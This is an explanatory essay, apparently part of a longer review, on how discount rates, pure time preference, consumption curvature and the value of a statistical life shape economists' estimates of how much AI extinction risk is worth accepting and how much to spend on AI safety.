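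harsimony calls it silly to assume that AI would change deaths but not births, and replaces b − m with a single rate of population growth. This exposes an odd feature of the model. If births fell by as much as deaths, population growth would be unchanged and so would welfare, and the cutoffs would return to 7.1% and 3.1%. The planner adds up the welfare of whoever is alive at each date, so it makes no difference whether one person lives for 200 years or two people live for 100 years each. In this social welfare function, longer lives have value only because they make the population larger. And if AI raised births as well, harsimony shows, the acceptable risk would rise in a straight line with population growth until it reached absurd levels.

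Jones anticipates the objection about births. Suppose the same number of people are born each year, everyone has a fixed lifespan, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling lifespans then causes a one-time doubling of the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk for this. Large risks can therefore be worth taking even without endless population growth, though 50% is well below 91%.

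The reversal disappears in Jones's later version of the model. As Houlden describes it, that version adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone born and separates the rate at which individuals discount their own later years from the social rate at which the planner discounts later generations. If individuals discount at 1% and AI halves a 1% death rate, each life is worth a third more, whenever it begins. This is Ord's case with k = 4/3, so the social rate cancels and the cutoff is about 25% when curvature is high. In the slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) confirms that, in the published version, society would take a 25% risk to halve mortality even at a social discount rate of zero. The individual rate still matters, because the same calculation would give 50% if people valued all their future years equally.

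### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

People who reject pure time preference may still discount the future, because it might not happen. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner build a model in which this is the only kind of discounting. Each year humanity faces an extinction risk M. If it survives, each person faces a risk of death m, and people have children at a rate b. The planner multiplies the weight on welfare by the following factor for each year into the future:

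(1 − M)·(1 − m)·(1 + b)

When births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms multiply to 1 and leave 1 − M, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If M is 1% a year, a year of welfare a century from now counts for 37% of a year today, even though the planner has no preference for the present as such. A purely selfish person would use (1 − M)·(1 − m), since dying in an extinction and dying individually are the same to that person.

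Growiec and Prettner conclude, paradoxically, that when people accept that the risk of extinction is higher than they had thought, they should discount the future more, which makes long-term investment less attractive, including investment in preventing extinction. The paper allows one exception, which is that people might approve an intervention if they believed it would lower the risk. But the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the cases that the paper's title brings to mind.

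Whether the paradox applies to prevention depends on ρ and on how long the protection lasts. The table gives the value of the future, and of two kinds of prevention, in years of present-day welfare, assuming constant population and flow utility.

| ρ | Extinction risk per year | Value of the future | Removing the risk for one year | Cutting the risk by a tenth for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 111 |
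| 0 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

With no pure time preference, a tenfold increase in the risk paradoxically makes a permanent reduction worth a tenth as much, because the future it protects is shorter. Removing the risk for a single year is worth one extra year however large the risk is. With pure time preference of 1% (ρ = 1%), a higher risk makes both kinds of prevention more valuable. Simulations in Jones's slides on safety spending show a similar pattern. When they give no weight to future generations, the best level of spending averages 8% of GDP if the extinction risk is between 0 and 2%, and 21% if it is between 0 and 10%.

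The paradox is more convincing for precautions whose benefits come late. A defence against an asteroid due in 200 years keeps 82% of its value if the yearly risk of extinction from other dangers is 0.1%, but only 13% if it is 1%. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone this century therefore has little reason to prepare for the asteroid.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why societies neglect extinction risk today. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that politicians act as if M were roughly zero, and a risk that people ignore can't be what makes them impatient. They also cite discount rates of about 5% a year in macroeconomic models and an average of 33% in experiments on individuals. An extinction risk of 0.1% or even 1% is small by comparison.

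### Should a fixed rate include a risk that policy can change?

Houlden notes that a 1% yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as discounting the future by 1% a year. This holds as long as nothing the planner does affects the risk. One planner might use 1% because later welfare matters less, and another because humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year. Both would assign the same value to a fixed stream of benefits. But news that the world is safer than expected should change only the second planner's rate, and only the second planner would pay to make it safer. The second planner's 1% is a forecast, although Growiec and Prettner stress that the calculation uses a speculative belief about the risk.

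A constant rate is also a poor forecast. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, applies Stern's allowance for extinction risk, 0.1% a year, to long periods. Humanity then has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. According to the post, AI is largely a transition risk, which humanity faces once and may then leave behind, whereas a danger like nuclear war recurs every year. A single 10% risk and a yearly risk of 0.1% both leave about a 90% chance of surviving the first century. After 1,000 years, the chance is still 90% with the single risk but 37% with the yearly one.

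Uncertainty about the yearly risk lowers the long-run rate further. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that Stern's figure of 0.1% was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is the average of 0.7% and 61%, or about 31%. A constant risk of 0.024% a year would give the same chance, and that is less than half the two estimates' average of 0.055%. A comment on another forum post, *the discount rate is not zero*, credits the economist Martin Weitzman with the general point that the effective rate over long periods approaches the lowest plausible one.

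A fixed allowance for catastrophe, such as the one in the UK Treasury's discount rate, is convenient for projects like roads that don't affect humanity's survival. In a decision about AI, it can reverse the answer. Suppose ρ is 0.5%, AI makes life 25% better, and AI also brings a lasting extinction risk of 0.5% a year that the world would otherwise avoid. A planner who adds this risk to ρ and discounts both futures at 1% would adopt AI even at an initial extinction risk of almost 20%. If the planner instead applies the extra 0.5% only to the future with AI, that future is worth 125 years of present-day welfare, compared with 200 without AI, and the planner would reject AI even if the initial risk were zero.

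## Should discount parameters be inferred from markets or chosen on ethical grounds?

After an economist takes extinction risk out of the discount rate, ρ and γ still need values. Economists who take the descriptive approach infer them from observed behaviour, mainly financial market returns, while those who take the prescriptive approach choose them by ethical argument.

The dispute goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". He still calculated how much a society with such a preference would save. The paper also distinguishes discounting welfare from discounting money. Anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% must value £1 now and £1.05 next year equally, however much they care about next year's welfare. An interest rate therefore does not directly measure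 ρ. Ramsey may not have held his objection to discounting welfare very firmly. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage, in which he wrote of the eventual death of everything that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher traces the labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" to a chapter that Kenneth Arrow and five co-authors wrote for the 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (*Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, 2017). Arrow later described a tension between the everyday habit of discounting future returns and fairness to later generations.

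### Stern and Nordhaus

The *Stern Review*, a report on climate change for the British government, set ρ at 0.1% and γ at 1. Stern justified this on ethical grounds, arguing that a future generation, if it exists, has "the same claim on our ethical attention as the current one". Nordhaus's 2007 reply used ρ = 1.5% and γ = 2, values chosen to make the discount rate match the return on actual investments. On this approach, the interest rates "prescribed by philosophers, economists, or the British government" are irrelevant.

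The table applies both sets of parameters to a $1 million loss 100 years from now, assuming consumption per person grows by 2% a year.

| Parameters | ρ | γ | Discount rate | Value of the loss today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's ρ, Stern's γ | 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | $32,000 |
| Stern's ρ, Nordhaus's γ | 0.1% | 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4,700 |

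Stern would spend about 26 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same loss. At 2% growth, the difference in γ contributes more to this gap than the difference in pure time preference, though people often describe the disagreement as one about pure time preference.

The discount rates that Stern and Nordhaus used depend on their growth forecasts. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, give 1.4% for Stern and a long-term rate of 4.5% for Nordhaus, while Kelleher puts Nordhaus's rate at roughly 6%. If damage to the climate made people 1% poorer every year, Nordhaus's parameters would give a negative rate of −0.5%, and a future loss would count for more than the same loss today. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, complains that many discussions of discounting go wrong partly because they pay too little attention to how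 large the damage could be.

### The case for following the market

One argument for market rates is opportunity cost. Kelleher gives the example of a climate project that costs $100 and produces $1,000 of benefits in 100 years. At a market return of 6%, the same $100 would grow to about $34,000, and an investment of $3 would be enough to produce the $1,000. A government that ignores market returns could spend a lot on helping future people and still leave them worse off than if it had invested the money.

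The philosopher John Broome replies that a private return leaves out the harm an investment does to others, and Kelleher considers this reply decisive. Most private investment adds to greenhouse gas emissions. To correct the market return for this harm, an economist must first decide how to weigh damage at different dates, which is what the discount rate was supposed to determine. Kelleher instead proposes listing all of an investment's effects on people's consumption, now and later, and discounting them at a separately chosen rate. Broome's reply applies at least as strongly to AI, because the return on an AI company's shares leaves out most of the risk the company imposes on everyone else.

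Another argument for inferring discount parameters from markets is that market rates reflect people's actual preferences. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that the long-term interest rate reflects the preferences of the marginal saver, who is indifferent between saving a little more and borrowing a little more. If people prefer to enjoy their income sooner, the argument goes, a government that spends their money should respect this.

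A related worry is that choosing discount parameters on ethical grounds gives a few experts too much power, whereas market rates at least depend on the choices of millions of people. Nordhaus accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", meaning that Stern would let a few officials decide what is good for everyone else. Governments do rely on a narrow group for this advice. In *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?*, Arrow, Cropper and colleagues report that the US Environmental Protection Agency asked 12 economists in 2011 how to discount effects on future generations.

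Finally, ethical parameters can demand extreme sacrifices. Ramsey calculated that without discounting, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, and admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. In the simplest growth model, where all income comes from capital with a return i, the best share of income to save is

(i − ρ)/(γi)

At a return of 4%, Stern's parameters imply saving 97.5% of income, and Nordhaus's imply 31%. Few people would accept that morality requires the present generation to live on 2.5% of its income. But this problem comes from combining a low ρ with a low γ. If ρ stays at 0.1% and γ rises to 3, the saving rate falls to 32.5%.

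Nordhaus used γ = 3 as an example, and Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor objected to what it implies about inequality today. If one person has five times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth 125 times as much to the poorer person (5³). Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would then do good even if 99% of it were lost on the way. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus supported such huge transfers from rich to poor. Beard and Kaczmarek think both sides misuse γ. They would use it only to measure how fast consumption loses value, and would put concern for equality between generations into ρ.

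### The case for choosing on ethical grounds

People save mostly for their own retirement and for their families. If someone plans to spend everything by the age of 90, their saving reflects when they prefer to consume, which is very little evidence of how much the welfare of strangers in 2200 should count. A discount rate inferred from their saving may also include their own risk of death, which is no reason for a society to neglect people who will be alive after that person dies.

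Future people also take no part in the borrowing and lending that set interest rates, and among people alive now, the rich have more influence because they have more to lend. The market rate therefore has little authority, for the same reason that a vote excluding nearly everyone affected would have little.

A third argument is that following the market is already an ethical decision. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, points out that even describing how a society discounts involves ethical judgments about who belongs to the society, how to describe each person's discounting, and how to combine the results. Kelleher similarly argues that economists on both sides recommend policies, so those in the camp labelled descriptive are doing much more than describing the world.

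Many economists are willing to adopt a social welfare function and recommend policies, but not to let moral reasoning influence the parameters. *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* (Kelleher and Wagner, 2018) argues that an economist who excludes moral reasoning when choosing the parameters should not present the results as a recommendation, and that such results can inform a policy choice but not determine it.

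Defenders of market rates reasonably reply that living people will bear the cost and that a democratic government is accountable to them. But this argument is about political legitimacy and has to be weighed against the interests of people who can't vote yet, so it doesn't make the choice of ρ a matter of measurement.

Someone who chooses ρ on ethical grounds can still set it above zero. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the passage of time weakens relationships, and with them the special duties people have to one another. They discuss the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's idea of discounting for kinship, since the next generation are the children of people now alive and later generations are increasingly distant relatives. Mogensen concedes that this would justify discounting by distance in the family tree rather than distance in time.

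### What a market rate leaves open

Even a modeller who fully accepts the descriptive approach gets only one number from the market, the return r, but must set two parameters in the Ramsey rule, ρ and γ. At 2% growth, a return of 5.5% fits ρ = 3.5% with γ = 1, ρ = 1.5% with γ = 2, and ρ = 0.1% with γ = 2.7.

These three pairs are interchangeable for valuing a small, certain payment, but not for a decision about AI. Suppose population is constant, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the world is safe without AI, and AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. The break-even risk is then 26% with the first pair, 4.3% with the second and 0.2% with the third. To choose between them, a descriptive economist needs separate evidence on γ, such as the studies of taxes and insurance, along with the moral premises behind those studies.

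Economists must also decide which market rate to use. Nordhaus matched the return on capital, whereas Drupp and colleagues describe a version of the approach that uses relatively safe assets such as government bonds. Reading ρ from a bond yield requires a theory of how people respond to uncertainty. If growth varies randomly from year to year, cautious people save more, and the Ramsey rule becomes

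r = ρ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

where σ² is the variance of growth. Rare disasters matter more. Under a formula that Drupp and colleagues set out, with γ = 2 and 2% growth in normal years, a 1% yearly chance that consumption halves reduces the gap between r and ρ from 4 percentage points to 0.9. Two economists could look at the same bond yield and infer values of ρ that differ by 3 percentage points, only because one of them allows for disasters.

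### Two rates for two questions

Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams proposed in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* (2012) that the two camps were confusing two rates. The first is used to decide whether a policy raises social welfare under a stated social welfare function, and it depends on ethical judgments about ρ and γ. The second is used to decide whether the people who gain from a policy could fully compensate those who lose (a potential Pareto improvement). This rate should match the market return, because the market determines how much compensation an investment could provide.

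Kelleher's climate project shows how the answers can differ. At Stern's rate of 2.1%, the $1,000 benefit is worth $125 today, more than the $100 cost, so the project raises welfare if people would otherwise have spent the money on themselves. At the market return of 6%, the benefit is worth only $3, so the project fails the compensation test. Future people would prefer to have the $100 invested in the market for them. Both answers are correct, and what the government should do depends partly on whether anyone will actually set the money aside for a century, which the compensation test doesn't require.

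Kelleher suggests that Nordhaus, despite appealing to opportunity cost, may be a descriptivist of the kind that Goulder and Williams describe. Kelleher distinguishes five approaches to discounting, criticises two, and finds the other three compatible to some degree. Some of the dispute is therefore about which question to ask. Kelleher's book *The Social Cost of Carbon: Ethics and the Limits of Climate Change Economics* (2025) examines the ethics of estimating the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, a figure that depends heavily on discounting.

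The distinction matters for AI because the break-even risk is calculated by comparing social welfare, which on Goulder and Williams's account requires the ethical rate. The market rate applies to questions about compensation, which makes little sense if the people who would receive it are dead.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting to advise an imaginary international organisation on public projects with effects over more than 100 years. The questions covered the discount rate, ρ, γ, growth, the risk-free interest rate, and how much weight to give ethics compared with market returns. About 200 of the 627 economists they identified replied.

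The median discount rate recommended by the economists surveyed was 2% and the mean was 2.3%, with answers from 0 to 10%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Their opinions on ρ varied more. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Most recommended a discount rate different from the one their own answers implied under the Ramsey rule, often because of uncertainty about growth or concerns about fairness that the rule leaves out. They gave ethical considerations an average weight of about 62%, so few of them fully supported either inferring parameters from markets or choosing them on ethical grounds.

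Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Of the 46 philosophers they identified with relevant publications, 29 replied, but only 15 gave numbers, and some questions received just 10 answers. Many of the philosophers were reluctant to reduce the problem to a few parameters. One objected to dividing the weight between ethics and market data at all, arguing that what justice requires depends on the facts.

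| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean discount rate | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Median discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Median ρ | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Median γ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Mean weight on ethics | 62% | 79% |

The philosophers' lower ρ and higher γ roughly cancel out. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median parameters into a climate model, the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists, and warming in 2100 was about 1.4°C for both. The sample of philosophers is very small, and the difference in γ is not statistically significant.

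At 2% growth, the median parameters imply similar discount rates, 2.5% for economists and 2.6% for philosophers, but they imply very different break-even risks for AI. In the example where AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the break-even risk is 62% with the economists' parameters and 4% with the philosophers'. The gap arises because utility has a ceiling at the philosophers' γ of 1.25 but not at the economists' γ of 1. Three of the ten philosophers who gave both parameters chose ρ = 0 and γ = 2, for which the break-even risk shrinks to zero.

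Stern's parameters justify larger sacrifices than Nordhaus's to protect the climate, but in this example they would also justify a higher risk of extinction, 75% compared with 4.3%. Stern did not choose them for this purpose, and the result depends on 10% growth continuing for millennia.

### What AI modellers do

Jones assumes a 1% rate of pure time preference net of births, without defending it. At γ = 2 and 2% growth, this implies a 5% discount rate on consumption, which is close to Nordhaus's rate and so would pass as an ordinary macroeconomic assumption. But Jones keeps the 1% fixed while varying γ, so the implied rate is 3% at γ = 1 and 7% at γ = 3. To fit every row of Jones's table to the same market return, an economist would have to lower ρ as γ rises.

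Growiec and Prettner try discount rates of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5%. They call 3% reasonable but rely mainly on the width of the range. They write that the rate may reflect short-sightedness, limited rationality, fear of death or extinction, and a preference for fairness between generations. A planner might want to respect a concern for fairness, but short-sightedness is a mistake that a planner would normally try to correct.

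The range of discount rates matters greatly at some values of curvature. With log utility and 30% growth, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction falls from 88% at a discount rate of 0.2% to 34% at 5%. Growiec and Prettner explain that more patient people would accept a higher risk, but their results reverse at a curvature of 1.5, where the tolerable risk rises from 0.08% at the lowest rate to about 0.3% at the highest. If AI is instead certain to cause extinction at a later date, a planner with a curvature of 1.5 would insist on a delay of at least 118 years at a rate of 5%, and 3,567 years at 0.2%.

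Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, are more explicit about their sources. They add an AI sector to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. Their model, DICE-AI, compares economic gains from AI with damage from the extra emissions, and does not include extinction risk. Growth per person settles at about 2.1% in the scenario where AI resembles earlier information technology, and reaches 4.1% by 2100 in the scenario where it resembles an industrial revolution.

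Their main results use the economists' mean answers from the survey by Drupp and colleagues, ρ = 1.1% and γ = 1.35. They then try the philosophers' mean answers, Stern's parameters, and those of Nordhaus's 2016 model (ρ = 1.5%, γ = 1.45). Unlike the latest version of DICE, they hold ρ constant so that a changing discount rate doesn't obscure the effects of AI. The table shows AI's benefits as a permanent percentage increase in consumption, and the share of those benefits that climate costs would cancel if climate policy remains weak.

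| Source of parameters | Gain, like information technology | Share cancelled | Gain, like an industrial revolution | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7.6% | 21% | 87% | 27% |
| Philosophers | 8.6% | 22% | 94% | 27% |
| Nordhaus | 4.2% | 17% | 50% | 18% |
| Stern | 47% | 32% | 922% | 45% |

A lower discount rate raises the climate costs, but it raises the value of faster growth by more in absolute terms. Stern's parameters therefore make AI look both more damaging to the climate and far more worthwhile. Ye and colleagues call Nordhaus's and Stern's parameters two "normative stances", which treats a value that Nordhaus took from the market as an ethical position.

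The philosophers' results are close to the economists' partly because Ye and colleagues use means. Nesje and colleagues report that a few philosophers gave very high values of ρ, which pull the mean well above the median of 0.075%. With so few answers, "the philosophers' rate" can depend on whether one uses the mean or the median. A further question is whether experts' moral views should be averaged at all.

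## Can market behaviour tell a society how to value its own extinction?

Economists also use market behaviour to put a value on survival. They calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs and the amount they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones applies the VSL to human extinction. Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and considers how much a society should pay to make it safer. The figures below come from the March 2025 version.

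### Jones's calculation

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen and arrives at 5–10% of income a year.

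The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. A person who cares only about their own life would want society to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

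Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the time available and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. The zeros come mainly from runs where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, so they mostly reflect factual uncertainty.

The weight given to future generations is a moral input, and it changes the results about as much as the factual inputs do. Jones adds a term for future generations' welfare and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as long to live. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The last two rows below extend Jones's formula to larger numbers of future people.

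| Future people counted, relative to today's population | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| 1 times | 29.5% |
| 10 times | 49% |
| 100 times | 68% |

Jones writes that the extra term is mathematically straightforward but that choosing its value raises "complicated philosophical issues". The baseline sets the term to zero, which avoids these issues but is also a moral choice. Jones uses this baseline to show that even a selfish society should spend a lot.

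### From small private risks to extinction

A VSL is estimated from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it by a much larger risk assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to remove a risk a hundred times as large. The table compares this shortcut with what Jones's utility function implies at γ = 2, when a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The figures are shares of a person's yearly consumption for the rest of their life.

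| Risk of death | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most a person would pay to remove it | Least a person would need to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No amount is enough |

The shortcut works well at Jones's 1%. At 10%, it overstates what people would pay and greatly understates the compensation they would need. At 20%, it implies they would pay more than they have. Jones's full model avoids this problem for payments, because people's remaining consumption becomes more valuable as they give more up.

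A VSL also depends on income. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari cites estimates that a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by 0.5–1%. In Jones's utility function, this percentage equals γ + 1/6 when a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the estimates imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. Groom and Maddison's evidence from taxes, saving and insurance points to 1.5, so an economist who wants to take γ from behaviour has to decide which behaviour to use. The choice matters a great deal for AI, because utility has a ceiling when γ is 1.5 but not when it is 0.8.

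Finally, someone who buys a smoke alarm expects the rest of humanity to survive if it fails. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones has to assume that losing all human life is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. As *The Paradox of Doom* implies, this assumption is harmless for a purely selfish person but not for someone who cares about their children. A parent might therefore pay much more to avoid a 1% risk of extinction than to avoid a 1% risk of dying in an accident. A smaller effect works in the other direction, since people may pay to stay alive partly because they don't want to leave their families bereaved.

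Adding people's concern for one another to the value of a statistical life (VSL) might be a mistake. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that people who care about the benefits others receive also care about the costs others bear, and if an analyst counts both, the two cancel out. But future people won't pay for today's safety measures, so concern for them doesn't cancel out and belongs in the term that Jones sets to zero.

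### What asteroid spending suggests

Chevalier looks for evidence in a case where a government has already paid to reduce a risk of extinction. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier uses a generous estimate of $3 billion for the cost. Without this work, the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying the US or a large part of it would be about 2.4 in a million. If the programme halves that chance, it lowers the risk over ten years by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,000 American lives on average. The government therefore paid around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable $7.5 million figure in Jones's paper.

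In Jones's baseline, a value of life one-tenth as large would reduce the best level of spending on AI safety from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Both values of life come from what Americans do, one from their jobs and purchases and the other from their government's budget.

Chevalier's estimate is rough. It assumes that each dollar bought the same amount of safety. The implied value of life would be higher if the first dollars bought the most safety or if the mission went better than NASA expected. It would be lower if the calculation included protection after the first ten years or the lives of people in other countries. Chevalier suggests that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find such small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only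 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. The budget may therefore be a poor measure of how much voters value survival.

The economist Joshua Gans, who reported Chevalier's figure as $750,000, draws a similar inference about AI. He writes that the reason society isn't slowing AI down is that its economic value is too high. This explanation treats the behaviour of companies and governments as a collective judgment that the benefits are worth the danger.

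### Why people may not pay alone for what they want together

Stephen Marglin's paper on saving for later generations, *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963), showed why inferring a society's values from market behaviour can fail. Someone who cares a little about future people may refuse to save an extra dollar for them if no one else does, but agree to a rule that makes everyone save one, because the rule achieves far more for the same personal sacrifice. An interest rate formed by separate decisions would then understate how much people care about the future.

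The same reasoning applies to extinction. Suppose a safety programme costs every American $100 and lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. At a VSL of $10 million, this is worth $1,000 to each of them. But the risk reduction from one person's $100 alone is worth only about three ten-thousandths of a cent to that person. A selfish person would therefore keep the $100 whatever others did, but would vote for a $100 tax on everyone. An economist who observed only voluntary payments would conclude that Americans placed almost no value on preventing extinction.

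In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), Amartya Sen distinguished the isolation paradox from the assurance problem. In the isolation paradox, each person does better by not contributing even if everyone else contributes, so the group needs an enforceable rule. In the assurance problem, each person is willing to contribute if the others do, so they only need to be confident that the others will. Two AI companies face an isolation paradox if each would race ahead even when the other was being careful. They face an assurance problem if each would prefer to be careful as long as the other was too. They may race in both cases, and the race would not show that either company thinks the risk is worth taking.

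This weakens Gans's inference more than Chevalier's. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and may not make the world much safer. But the US government can tax everyone, and Chevalier's calculation counts only American lives. If the government had followed the usual VSL, it would have spent about ten times as much per life, even if it cared about nobody abroad. The fact that citizens and countries act separately can't fully explain that gap, although confusion about small probabilities might.

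### What bond prices can and can't show

Bond prices are another possible source of evidence, because investors have reason to save less if they expect either great wealth or extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the Ramsey rule to estimate the effect. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, ordinary growth of 1% gives a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 2%, while AI-driven growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction also raises the rate. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from the low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

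Even if markets were perfectly efficient, bond prices would reveal nothing about how bad extinction is. Suppose an investor can buy b bonds at price p, each of which pays one unit of consumption next year. Let c₀ and c₁ be consumption this year and next, β the weight on next year's welfare, δ the chance of extinction before then, and X the value the investor gives to extinction. The investor chooses b to maximise

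u(c₀ − pb) + β·[(1 − δ)·u(c₁ + b) + δ·X]

The number of bonds has no effect on X, so X drops out of the decision. When the investor is content to hold no extra bonds, the price is

p = β·(1 − δ)·u′(c₁)/u′(c₀)

A bond's price falls as δ rises, but it is the same whether the investor considers extinction no worse than an ordinary death or a million times worse, because a dead investor cannot use the payment.

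X does affect how much the investor would pay to reduce the chance of extinction. Per unit of δ, this amount is

β·(u(c₁) − X)/u′(c₀)

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a similar measure for individual deaths. It can be estimated from market behaviour because people can buy safer cars or take safer jobs. Nobody can buy a noticeably lower risk of human extinction for themselves, so X can't be inferred from market prices.

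Bond prices can't reveal whether investors expect extinction or paradise. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that extinction ("doom") and a world without scarcity ("bliss") have the same effect on asset prices, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. The paper sets the value of life after either event to zero, but any other number would produce the same prices.

The evidence on what investors believe is also ambiguous. A later version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, whereas the simple theory predicts that yields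 should rise if AI brings faster growth or a risk of extinction.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If all 30 changes were permanent and cumulative, they would total about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that fit optimism about AI. For example, gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

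### Consumers, citizens and certain victims

Some philosophers object to using willingness to pay even when economists can measure it well. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Mark Sagoff argued that people pursue what they want for themselves as consumers, but judge what their community should do as citizens. Sagoff asked students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley as it was and many would have visited the resort, but nearly all opposed building it. Similarly, someone can pay for an AI assistant and vote to ban more powerful systems without being inconsistent. For Sagoff, the vote expresses a judgment that others should assess by the reasons behind it, not by how much the voter would pay.

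Sagoff's distinction explains why purchases can't settle a collective decision, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. People can tell a pollster that asteroid defence should be a top priority without giving anything up. Citizens who deliberate carefully still have to choose between safety research, hospitals and lower taxes, and any budget they agree on implies some value for the lives it protects.

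In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), John Broome objected to the value of a statistical life (VSL) itself. Suppose a project exposes a million people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would accept the risk for $100. The project can then go ahead for $100 million in compensation, and about ten people will die. If everyone knew in advance who the ten were, no sum would be enough to compensate them. Broome argued that not knowing who will die is a poor reason to approve a project that would otherwise be unacceptable.

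The objection applies differently to extinction. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so the average payment doesn't hide a small group who are certain to lose. If every living person understood the risk and accepted it, the case for respecting their choice would be stronger than in Broome's example. But many people would refuse, and future people can't be asked. Even those who accepted couldn't be compensated if the gamble failed.

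### Willingness to pay as a political basis

Shulman and Thornley defend willingness to pay as a basis for policy in a democracy, though they don't claim that it measures everything bad about extinction. They argue that a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose most citizens' support. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require people to pay little more than is in their own interest, and they argue that it already justifies far more spending than governments now undertake.

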